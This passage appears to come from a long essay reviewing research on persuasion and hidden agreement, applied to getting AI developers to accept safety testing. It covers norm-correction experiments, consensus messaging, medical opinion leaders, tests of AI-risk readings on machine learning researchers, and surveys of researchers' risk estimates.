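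The researchers then showed a random half of the men the true figure for their session. Afterwards, every participant chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had seen the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. The increase came entirely from men who had underestimated their neighbours' support. Three to five months later, the men who had seen the figure were more likely to report that their wives had applied for a job outside the home (about 16%, compared with 6%) or had an interview for one (about 6%, compared with 1%). The study was too small to show whether more of the women had found work.

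Bursztyn and colleagues also tested the idea on women looking for work. A Saudi survey company offered about 300 of them a choice between making calls from home and interviewing people in shopping malls for 20% more pay. The company told some of them that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. This raised the share who chose the mall job from 18% to 33%, and the share who turned up for it from 15% to 26%.

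Such mistakes may persist partly because people don't discuss the subject. Men who often discussed it with male friends and relatives judged others' views fairly accurately, while those who rarely did were far off. However, the finding seems to depend on the exact question. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports that male and female students at King Saud University also underestimated support for women's employment, but their answers followed a markedly different pattern on questions about its effect on the family. Similarly, engineers might be right about how many colleagues worry about catastrophic risk but wrong about how many would accept a delayed release, so a company would have to ask both questions.

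### What Czech citizens believed about their doctors

People can also misjudge the views of experts they trust. *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) reports a February 2021 survey of 9,650 Czech doctors, conducted through the professional body that all doctors in the country must join. Of these doctors, 89% trusted the approved COVID-19 vaccines and 90% were vaccinated or planned to be. The public's most common guess was that only 50% of doctors trusted the vaccines. The researchers suspect that the press contributed to this mistake by giving equal time to supporters and sceptics.

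In March 2021 the researchers showed the doctors' answers to 1,050 adults, chosen at random from a broadly representative sample of 2,101. The other 1,051 saw nothing about the doctors. Two weeks later, those who had seen the answers put the share of doctors who trusted the vaccines 5 percentage points higher than the others did. Once vaccines were available to all adults in July, their vaccination rate was about 4 points higher than the other group's 70% to 75%. The gap was still there in November, after a severe wave of infections and months of government campaigning. Because participants reported their own vaccinations, the researchers checked the reports against a separate survey and official certificates, and found no sign that seeing the answers had led people to exaggerate.

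An increase of 4 points is large for a single message that costs almost nothing. The message persuaded roughly one in seven of the people who would otherwise have remained unvaccinated. Yet most people barely changed their view of the doctors. The average guess had been 61%, nearly 30 points too low, so the 5-point rise closed only about a sixth of the gap. Some participants may have forgotten the figure, and others may have doubted it. They had some reason to, since only 24% of the doctors surveyed responded, although 88% of Czech doctors did later get vaccinated.

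Other vaccine experiments have had mixed results with such messages. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* reports that Americans who learned of the medical consensus became more favourable to vaccination, but the sample was small and unrepresentative. In studies from December 2021, *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* found that people who perceived more agreement among experts were more likely to support vaccination, but found no evidence that this perception caused their support. By then vaccines had been widely available for months, so many of the people who were easiest to persuade had probably already been vaccinated.

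### Agreement among scientists

Researchers have tested messages about scientific agreement most often on climate change. They usually report effects as a fraction of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ from one another. An effect of 0.5 would put the average person who saw the message above about 69% of those who did not, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines. A single message raised people's estimates of agreement among scientists by an average of 0.55 standard deviations, but raised their own belief in the scientific claim by only 0.12. An effect of 0.12 puts the average recipient's belief above that of about 55% of people who saw no message. The average effects were smaller, at 0.36 and 0.08, in the few experiments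 with plans registered in advance, though the difference may be due to chance.

The effects shrink further for outcomes closer to action. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) told some of their 10,527 participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. The effect was 0.47 on perceived agreement, 0.10 on belief that humans are the main cause and 0.05 on worry. The effect on support for public action was 0.02, and the evidence slightly favoured no effect. Other participants saw the 97% figure and also learned that 88% of surveyed climate experts considered climate change a crisis. Adding the second figure did not increase worry or support for action, perhaps because most people already had a fairly accurate idea of it.

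Većkalov and colleagues found that people who distrust scientists revised their estimates of scientific agreement more than others did in response to these messages, probably because their estimates had been lower to begin with. The messages also do not seem to backfire with political opponents. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, examined 20 experiments with 19,200 participants. Some conservatives may have resented the messages, but across the experiments the researchers found no evidence that the messages pushed them the other way.

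*Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* describes an experiment in which some people saw a message about the scientific consensus on climate change together with a real petition that denied any consensus. The petition largely cancelled the message's effect, but additional messages that prepared people for the misinformation preserved up to two thirds of the effect. The petition was misleading about climate science, but AI researchers do disagree about catastrophic risk, so a campaign that claimed near-unanimity among them would be false, and any well-known sceptic could discredit it in one interview.

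### Respected colleagues in medicine

Most participants in the climate experiments were members of the public, who have little direct influence over climate change. Researchers have also tested several ways of persuading doctors, who are a better comparison for AI engineers because they can change their own practice immediately.

In Ontario, hospitals and obstetricians received a nationally endorsed statement recommending fewer caesarean sections. Between 87% and 94% of obstetricians knew about it, and more than 80% agreed with it. Their attitudes already matched its recommendations before it appeared. Yet only a third said it had changed their practice. *Retailing Research* finds that guidelines in general inform doctors and make them more favourable to the research, but that few studies, if any, have shown that guidelines alone bring practice much closer to the research.

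A later trial in Ontario compared two ways of getting doctors to follow a guideline on women who had previously had a caesarean and could often attempt a vaginal birth. In one group of doctors, a local opinion leader taught colleagues about the guideline. A second group received reports on their own performance, and a third served as a comparison. The researchers checked the records of all 3,552 cases. After two years, the performance reports had made no difference to the rates of attempted or completed vaginal births. Among doctors taught by an opinion leader, attempts were 46% more common and vaginal births 85% more common. The overall caesarean rate fell only in that group, and the researchers found no harm to patients from either method.

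The Ontario result is unusually strong. An early review covered eight trials with more than 296 health professionals. Seven of the trials measured practice, and six of those found some improvement, but the improvement was both statistically significant and clinically important in only two. *Local opinion leaders* (Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) also covers later trials. It includes trials that combined opinion leaders with other measures, which makes it harder to say how much the leaders themselves contributed.

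Opinion leaders seem to have less influence when a change feels dangerous. Soumerai, McLaughlin and Gurwitz (1998) tested whether opinion leaders, combined with performance reports, could change how doctors treat heart attacks. The combination sped up the use of aspirin and beta-blockers, which are fairly safe. It did not increase elderly patients' use of clot-dissolving drugs, which are effective but riskier. Nearly two thirds of the eligible patients who did not get these drugs were over 85, had other severe illnesses or had arrived at hospital late, so their doctors may have had good reasons to hesitate. The use of lidocaine, an outdated treatment, fell by about half whether or not opinion leaders were involved. Without a comparison group, the researchers might have credited the leaders with a change that was already under way.

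In Watts and Dodds's simulations, well-connected people were often no better than others at starting a cascade. This is compatible with the Ontario trial, because Watts and Dodds counted only a person's contacts, while the opinion leaders in Ontario had a guideline to teach and colleagues who mostly agreed with it already. Likewise, at Larch, the imaginary AI company, a respected engineer who spends a month helping each team set up a safety test might achieve more than a famous scientist who signs a statement in favour of testing.

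### Speakers who argue against their own interest

A warning is better evidence when the speaker would have preferred not to give it. Suppose a manager at Larch thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. A consultant who sells safety tests would warn about 90% of dangerous models, but also about 60% of safe ones, so the consultant's warning should raise the manager's estimate only to 27%. Larch's sales director loses a bonus if the release is late, and so would warn about only 30% of dangerous models and 2% of safe ones. A warning from the director should raise the estimate to 79%. Because the director would miss most of the dangerous models, the director's silence would be only weak evidence that the model is safe.

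The calculation depends on what the listener believes about the speaker's motives. Suppose the manager suspects that talk of danger makes Larch's products sound powerful, and that the director would therefore warn about 20% of safe models. The director's warning then raises the estimate to 27%, as the consultant's warning does. So it matters whether critics are right to call AI executives' warnings marketing. An executive could answer them by doing something that marketing can't explain, such as delaying a profitable product. Similarly, the Czech doctors told the public that they trusted the vaccines and that they were getting vaccinated themselves.

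Real listeners may not weigh motives so carefully. The two speakers may also differ in what they know, since a sales director has probably never tested a model for biological misuse. A stronger source would be someone with both the knowledge and a reason to stay silent, such as the engineer who built the model.

### Applying the results to AI developers

Messages about expert agreement work by giving outsiders information that experts already have. Many AI developers are experts themselves, or work beside them, and may learn little from an announcement that other researchers are worried. They could still be wrong about what their closest colleagues think, as the men in Riyadh were about their neighbours. The Saudi procedure would therefore suit a company better than a slogan about consensus. Staff would answer a question anonymously, guess how the others had answered, and then see the true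 figure.

The experiments also involved only small sacrifices. A player in the naming game risked 10 cents a round, and the Saudi men gave up a $5 gift card. The vaccine was free and protected the person who took it. The doctors in Ontario changed a routine practice, but they did not lose patients to competitors by following the guideline. No one in these studies stood to lose a business, so the studies offer no direct evidence about costly restraint.

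Andreoni's formula shows roughly how higher stakes would affect the tipping point. The students gained from the new norm, so b was positive and the tipping point was always below 50%. Suppose a safety test would cost Larch 20 even if every other company ran it, and the largest penalty for differing from the rest of the industry is 100. Then b is −20 and the tipping point rises to 60%. If the test cost Larch more than 100, Larch would refuse to run it even after all its rivals had adopted it.

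The penalty for being out of step kept the students from changing, but without such a penalty Larch might never adopt the test. If customers, recruits and insurers doubled the penalty to 200, the tipping point would be 55% of companies for a test that cost 20 and 80% for one that cost 120. Until adoption reached the tipping point, however, any company that went first would face the same penalty.

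## Tests of persuasion on AI researchers

The experiments on vaccines, climate change and childbirth did not involve AI developers. Only a few researchers have tested arguments about catastrophic risk on people who build AI. Most did so in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, when the danger was more hypothetical than it is now.

### Which readings researchers liked

Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, tested eight introductions to AI risk on about 28 machine learning researchers. They picked the researchers at random from people with papers at three leading conferences in 2021. Each researcher read or watched all eight and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

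The researchers most liked *More Is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, giving it an average rating of 5.7. Steinhardt compares an engineering approach to safety, which starts from problems in existing systems, with a philosophical approach, which reasons about very advanced ones. A talk by Vael Gates about interviews with AI researchers came second, at 5.4. One reader calculated that a gap that large would arise by chance 29% of the time even if researchers liked both equally, so the order of the top two means little. A talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last. The table shows the approximate ranks, with a range where the scores were close.

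| Introduction | Liking | Agreement | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt, *More Is Different for AI* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vael Gates, talk on researchers' views | 2 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Sam Bowman, essay for language researchers | 3–5 | 2–5 | 3 |
| John Schulman, *Frequent arguments about alignment* | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Paul Christiano, talk on alignment research | 6–7 | not ranked | 4–7 |
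| Ajeya Cotra, essay on why alignment could be hard | 6–7 | 6–7 | 4–7 |
| Joe Carlsmith, talk on power-seeking AI | 8 | 6–7 | 8 |

In their comments, the researchers asked for empirical evidence and wanted to hear from other AI researchers. They disliked philosophy, speculation and any emphasis on fear or extinction. Gates and Burns concluded that technical material written by and for machine learning researchers worked best. They also noticed that people already worried about AI tended to admire the three introductions at the bottom of the table, so campaigners' taste may be a poor guide to what persuades researchers.

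The study was a small pilot, and it can't separate the effect of an introduction's style from that of its content or author. Participants saw the authors' names, and a reader may find a claim insightful from a famous colleague that they would find speculative from a stranger. They also all went through the material in the same order, with Carlsmith's talk fourth and Gates's seventh. Gates's high rating is an exception to the conclusion about authors, because Gates is not an AI researcher, but the talk reported what the audience's peers thought.

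### Liking, agreeing and changing one's mind

Suppose an engineer at Larch, the imaginary AI company, already thinks that advanced models will be hard to control. The engineer enjoys an elegant essay that makes this point and agrees with all of it, but the essay doesn't change the engineer's views. A colleague reads a gloomy essay, dislikes it and rejects its conclusion, but raises their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 5%. The first essay would still score much higher on the questions that Gates and Burns asked.

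How informative the researchers found an essay did not always match how much they liked it or agreed with it. They disliked Cotra's essay and disagreed with it, but found it about as informative as the essays by Schulman and Russell, which they liked better.

A climate campaign gives a stronger reason not to rely on people's stated preferences. In *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) worked with the protest group Extinction Rebellion to test messages on more than 350,000 Facebook users in three cities. People had said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them. In the trial, urgent messages that told people what to do worked better, according to the London School of Economics. Alarm might still fail with AI researchers, who have professional reasons to distrust it, but their ratings of messages aren't enough to show whether it would.

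### The dispute over choosing appealing arguments

Readers of the Gates and Burns study argued about whether campaigners should use its results. One pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. This reader thought a typical researcher might enjoy the posts and change nothing, while someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment is a real field and hear the basic case for worrying. Another reader suspected that researchers simply liked safety arguments that left out the main safety concerns. Gates agreed that the introductions differed in content as well as presentation, and said there was no data on what researchers thought after reading each one.

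A third reader defended mild introductions, suggesting starting with ideas that fit a person's existing views and letting the person work out the implications. A few months later, the person might be more open to the argument about extinction, or even think of it themselves.

This alarmed a critic, who feared that campaigners would choose arguments by how convincing they were rather than by whether they were true. Such methods work equally well for false claims. The critic also thought that people won over in this way would make poor alignment researchers, because the work depends on careful reasoning.

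The defender answered that nobody had proposed saying anything untrue, and that they would be happy for someone who dismissed AI risk to use the same approach in return. Suggesting a topic also leaves people free to reach a different conclusion, which is harder when a campaigner pushes one from the start. Another participant went further and argued that time was too short to insist on truthfulness, but the defender rejected that too.

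The critic's worry applies more to leaving out a conclusion than to postponing it. If a speaker first explains that a model's internal workings are hard to understand and later explains why this could be catastrophic, listeners can judge the whole argument. If the speaker hides this concern to recruit them, they will have good reason to feel deceived when they find out. Under Ruthenis's rule, planners should drop any plan that would discredit them if everyone knew the reasoning behind it, so a speaker may raise the concern later but may not hide it.

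One reader raised the more basic objection that asking how to frame the arguments assumes they are correct. The reader suggested that campaigners might learn more by asking why knowledgeable researchers reject them. Gates replied that the interviews described in the talk had covered this question.

### Interviews and conversations

Gates held those interviews in February and March 2022 with 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to major conferences. Gates put two arguments to them: that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. The researchers were split on both. Some of the doubters expected developers to solve these problems in the normal course of their work, or to catch them in testing before release.

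Five to six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These figures are more encouraging than anything in the ratings study, but they're hard to interpret. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows how many would have changed their minds anyway as AI improved. A "lasting effect" could include becoming more confident that the warnings were wrong. Few people accepted the invitation to be interviewed, and those who did were probably friendlier and more curious than those who didn't.

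Of the 55 interviewees who answered a question about working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. The share among all interviewees was probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who had dismissed the arguments. Almost all of the 13 wanted to learn more first, or needed a specific research problem or some incentive. Of those who weren't interested, some said the problem was not theirs to solve, and others wanted to see examples of the danger in existing systems.

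*Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) reports similar reactions from 100 to 200 conversations, mostly with doctoral students. Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Germany, found that people were less likely to listen if the conversation began with human extinction, and became more interested when it began with a technical problem, such as how to understand or control a model. Extinction often came up anyway, but only after about half an hour. Hobbhahn also had more success with research papers than with blog posts, and when explaining why some people worry rather than trying to convert anyone.

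The few professors and postdoctoral researchers in Hobbhahn's sample were the quickest to dismiss the problem. Hobbhahn suggests this was because their status depended on their existing research and because they had seen many waves of excitement about AI come to nothing. The second reason has been much weaker since 2022.

Even people who agreed that the problem was serious rarely changed what they did. Many preferred to describe their existing research so that it sounded more like safety, which Hobbhahn found understandable because doctoral students need publications. In a later comment on conversations with lawmakers, journalists and campaigners, Hobbhahn guessed that fewer than one in ten acted differently or spread the message. Gates's 15% and Hobbhahn's impressions both suggest that people change their beliefs more easily than their behavior, even when the new behavior would cost an employer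 nothing.

Hobbhahn says that detailed arguments like Cotra's about how deep learning could go wrong usually worked well in person, although the researchers in the ratings study disliked Cotra's essay. In conversation, a speaker can answer objections as they come up. But people are also more polite face to face, and Hobbhahn judged their reactions without any formal measure.

### Field's reading experiment

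To test whether a text changes minds, researchers have to assign texts at random and measure people's beliefs before and after reading. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, did both. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) took part.

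Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Examples are "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" and "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Each then read one of four short extracts and rated the statements again:

- Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, a summary of the alignment problem by the co-author of a leading AI textbook
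- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an older warning that deals mainly with other technologies
- Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a dramatic near future
- a WIRED article about preventing the misuse of AI, which served as the baseline because it does not mention existential risk

Participants found Russell's extract the most convincing. Field could not distinguish any extract's effect on their beliefs from chance, although there was a slight trend towards more concern. Some participants complained of naive extrapolation from a trend, or of drama in place of evidence. The researchers in the 2022 study had made similar complaints, but they had ranked Russell's essay only in the middle of the eight texts, so a text's ranking depends partly on the texts it is compared with.

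Field's experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Only 87 participants reached the final part, or about 22 for each extract if the groups were equal. If people's answers before and after reading had a correlation of 0.8, a comparison between two extracts would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least half a standard deviation, or about 0.6 points on the five-point scale. Messages about scientific agreement, by comparison, raised people's belief in the science by an average of only 0.12 standard deviations, and Field would almost certainly have missed an effect of that size.

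The extracts took less than five minutes to read, and participants answered again straight away, so the experiment could not detect a change of mind that needed weeks of thought. The results could also be skewed if people who disliked an extract were more likely to drop out. Ruthenis claimed in 2025 that nearly all researchers who cared about AI risk had already made up their minds. Field's results are compatible with that claim, but also with a modest effect that would matter across thousands of researchers.

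### Familiarity and concern

Field also found that participants who knew less about safety research tended to be less worried. For example, participants who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Another term, "scalable oversight", means supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. Of the participants who knew this term well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

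Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research, in which case teaching the concepts would increase concern. But concern could instead lead to familiarity, since people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and those who find the subject implausible will probably never read enough to learn the technical terms.

The correlation could also come from the mix of people in the sample. About 9% were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme in which Field also took part. They know the terms from their jobs, and they were far less likely than the others to call the risks overstated. If they averaged 3.5 on Field's 0-to-4 familiarity scale, everyone else averaged about 1.1, and familiarity made no difference to concern within either group, the gap between the groups would by itself produce a correlation of about −0.23.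 These averages are guesses, but the calculation shows that the correlation could appear even if teaching the concepts to an ordinary engineer had no effect.

### Messages for the general public

Researchers have run larger tests on the general public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. The 18 messages covered six themes. Those about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. This method ranks the messages against one another, so one has to come last even if all of them would move people to act.

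In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, reported a randomised trial measuring how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms from AI. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction 14. Trippenbach and colleagues had not included environmental harm in their test, which may help explain why jobs did so well in it.

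Some critics object that extinction warnings might distract people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. The warnings made people more concerned about catastrophe, but concern about present harms remained high. Extinction messages can therefore change beliefs, even though they do badly when tested against other messages.

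These results matter most to campaigners who want votes and petitions. An engineer at Larch who learns that AI threatens jobs has no obvious reason to test the next model for biological misuse. Researchers and the public both seem to prefer arguments about concrete dangers to arguments about abstract ones, but the most useful example for an engineer would be a technical failure in a real system.

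### A trial that would settle more

The Hugging Face attack was a failure of this kind, and some interviewees in 2022 had asked for examples from existing systems. A better trial could randomly divide AI researchers into four groups. The first would read a technical article unrelated to safety, the second a technical account of the Hugging Face attack, and the third the same account followed by an explicit argument that more capable systems could cause a catastrophe. The fourth would discuss that account and argument with an interviewer for half an hour.

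Comparing the second and third groups would show whether stating the alarming conclusion puts researchers off, which the readers of the Gates and Burns study could only guess at. The organisers could show the author's name to half of each reading group to measure how much reputation matters. They could also ask about some claims with strong evidence and others with weak evidence, to address the worry about truth-seeking. A text that made people more confident in both kinds of claim would be persuading them without improving their judgement.

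The organisers would ask about beliefs before the reading, right after it and six months later. They would also check what participants had done, for example whether they had added a safety test to their own project. If 5% of the first group did so and 10% of another, the trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is roughly 1,700 people in total, and recruiting them would take about 17,000 invitations at Field's response rate. Colleagues might pass the texts to one another, so the organisers would have to assign whole research teams to the same group, which would require even more people.

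## Surveys of what AI researchers believe about risk

A trusted source can reveal hidden agreement among AI researchers only if that agreement exists. Many researchers might privately worry about risk while assuming that their colleagues do not, just as the men in Riyadh underestimated their neighbours' support for working women. Finding out requires asking researchers what they believe and what they think their colleagues believe.

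*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which AI Impacts, a research group, asked researchers to estimate the probability of extreme outcomes. A team at University College London asked researchers what worried them in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2023), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, and also asked them to guess their colleagues' answers. Field recorded participants' views before the reading experiment began.

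| Survey | Fieldwork | People invited | Answers analysed | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Authors at five leading AI conferences and one journal | 2,778 | 15% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | Authors of AI papers on a preprint website | 4,260 | 7.6% began it, 4.3% are in the analysis |
| Michael and colleagues | May–June 2022 | Authors of at least two recent papers on computational linguistics | 327 | About 5% of those eligible |
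| Field | Published in 2025 | Mostly authors at the NeurIPS conference | 111 | About 10% |

### The chance of an extremely bad outcome

AI Impacts asked researchers to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for the extremely bad outcome was 5%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. Still, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

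Each respondent also answered a more direct question, chosen at random from three. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or time period specified.

| Cause or period in the question | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
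| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

People who were asked about the chance of extinction from losing control of AI gave an average answer of 19.4%, while people who were asked about extinction from AI advances of any kind gave an average of 16.2%. The first chance can't be higher than the second, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Naming a specific cause probably made the danger easier to imagine.

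Other changes in wording had far larger effects. Respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but even odds that machines could do every job only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on whether the question included the odds of other rare events. The exact medians therefore deserve little trust. A safer conclusion is that a large minority of these researchers take extinction seriously, because that result appeared with all four wordings.

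### The greatest worry

The London survey seems to contradict this. In it, 3,718 people answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers assigned each answer up to three topics. Malicious use was the most common, at 11%, followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Alignment and control came up in 4% of the answers and existential risk in 3%. On a separate question, 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

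Suppose a researcher at Larch, the imaginary AI company, puts the chance of a good long-run outcome at 60%, a middling one at 28% and an extremely bad one at 12%. The researcher is also nearly certain that criminals will use AI to imitate people's voices this year, because it has already happened to a relative. AI Impacts would count this researcher among the 38% who give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If the London team asked for the researcher's greatest worry, the answer would be "voice scams", so the researcher would not be counted in the 3%. The researcher would probably also be among the 87% who say that the benefits outweigh the risks.

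Both surveys' results would roughly fit a group of 100 researchers in which 38 give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, seven of those 38 name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, and the other 31 name something more immediate. Some researchers do combine such views. In a longer version of the NLP paper, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) report that 23% of respondents expected their field to do good overall and also found it plausible that AI would cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war.

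The 3% also depends on how the London team categorized answers. It counted advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment separately. Adding these to existential risk and alignment brings the total to as much as 12%. Someone who most feared a terrorist with an AI-designed virus might have been counted under malicious use, even though such an attack could be catastrophic.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all. They argue that this treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain and divided they are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. The objection about privileged knowledge is a good one, and Grace and colleagues themselves warn that AI experts are not experts in forecasting. The objection about hidden disagreement applies more to a headline median than to the survey, which published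 the whole spread of answers.

However, asking researchers only for their greatest worry leaves out their other worries, even serious ones. In the AI Impacts survey, 73% of respondents said that AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern. Most of them would presumably name a different worry if asked for only one. The London results are good evidence that existential risk doesn't dominate researchers' thinking, but they can't show how many researchers dismiss it.

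Another survey, by Bao and colleagues, avoids both problems by grouping 2,352 AI scientists according to the risks and benefits they perceived. O'Donovan and colleagues report that the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with only 21% of the public.

### Support for safety work and for slowing down

Researchers agree most about safety research. In 2023, 70% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey wanted society to prioritize it more, up from 49% in 2016. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

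But 43% of Field's participants agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of participants agreed with both statements. They may think that public warnings go too far but that the danger still deserves some professional attention. A campaigner who quoted only one of these figures would mislead people.

Agreeing that a problem matters doesn't make researchers want to work on it. In a survey, AI Impacts described Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system will give people exactly what they ask for, which may not be what they want. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on than other problems in AI. Koen Holtman had predicted much the same in response to Ruthenis's essay.

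Only a minority of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 wanted AI progress to slow down. AI Impacts asked which speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and told them to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so they had no reason to fear losing ground to a rival. Even so, only 35% preferred slower progress, while 27% preferred the current speed and 38% wanted faster progress. Researchers who wanted a slowdown would have learned from a poll like the one in Andreoni's experiment that they were outnumbered.

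Milder forms of restraint are more popular. O'Donovan and colleagues found that two thirds of researchers wanted the people who create AI systems to be held responsible for the effects. They also describe two surveys from 2025. In one, by the Pew Research Center, 1,013 AI experts were more optimistic about the technology than the American public but, like the public, wanted more regulation. In the other, 77% of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing human-level general AI directly. However, choosing an acceptable balance in a survey commits respondents to nothing. All these results are statements of belief, and they are weak evidence of who would accept a delayed release.

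### What researchers think their colleagues believe

The NLP survey is the most direct test of hidden agreement. Respondents said whether they agreed with 32 statements, then guessed what percentage of researchers in their field would agree, choosing from five ranges such as 20–40%. The table shows some of the results. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a term deliberately left undefined in the survey.

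| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| Understanding AGI and its risks and benefits should be a significant priority for the field | 58% | 56% |
| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 41% | 35% |
| AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
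| NLP research will have a positive impact on the world | 87% | 71% |
| The field focuses too much on scores in standard tests | 88% | 65% |
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |

Researchers' average guess of how many of their peers found an AI catastrophe plausible was only one percentage point too high. Most did not find it plausible, and researchers on average knew this, so it was not a case of pluralistic ignorance. The average researcher would have learned almost nothing new if the true figure had been published.

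But an average can hide large individual errors. Across all the statements, respondents' guesses were typically off by about 20 percentage points, and those who felt completely confident did worst. 31% guessed that fewer than a fifth of their colleagues favoured regulation, when two-fifths did. A supporter of regulation who made this mistake would have felt much more alone than they were and might have spoken up after seeing the result, although they would still have been in the minority.

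The biggest errors concerned research methods and the field's general prospects. Respondents underestimated how many colleagues expected AI to transform society, and greatly overestimated how many thought that scale alone would be enough. Some of the error may only reflect caution, since people who are unsure tend to guess near the middle. The average guesses for the 32 statements all fell between 35% and 73%, while actual agreement ranged from 17% to 89%. Such cautious guesses would overstate support for unpopular views and understate it for popular ones, even if nobody held a firm false belief about colleagues.

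Some respondents complained that "all-out nuclear war" was too strong and said they would have agreed with milder wording, so the 36% probably leaves out some people with serious concerns. "Plausible" is vague, and could mean a 1% chance or a 30% chance. The survey took place about six months before ChatGPT was released, so it can't show whether researchers still judge one another's fears so accurately.

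### Who answered

Most of the people AI Impacts invited did not respond. If the non-respondents were only half as likely as respondents to give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, the share among everyone invited would be 22% instead of 38%. To avoid attracting only worried people, AI Impacts described the topic in the invitation as the future of AI progress and paid respondents $50. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI risk, funded the study, so sceptics may want to see it repeated with money from other funders.

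The surveys underrepresent the people with the most influence. In an earlier version of the AI Impacts paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) compared samples of respondents and non-respondents. Researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. The 2019 survey of conference authors reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) also overrepresented academics and researchers who were less productive or less cited. Ruthenis's plan depended on leading researchers and company heads, whose opinions these surveys capture least well.

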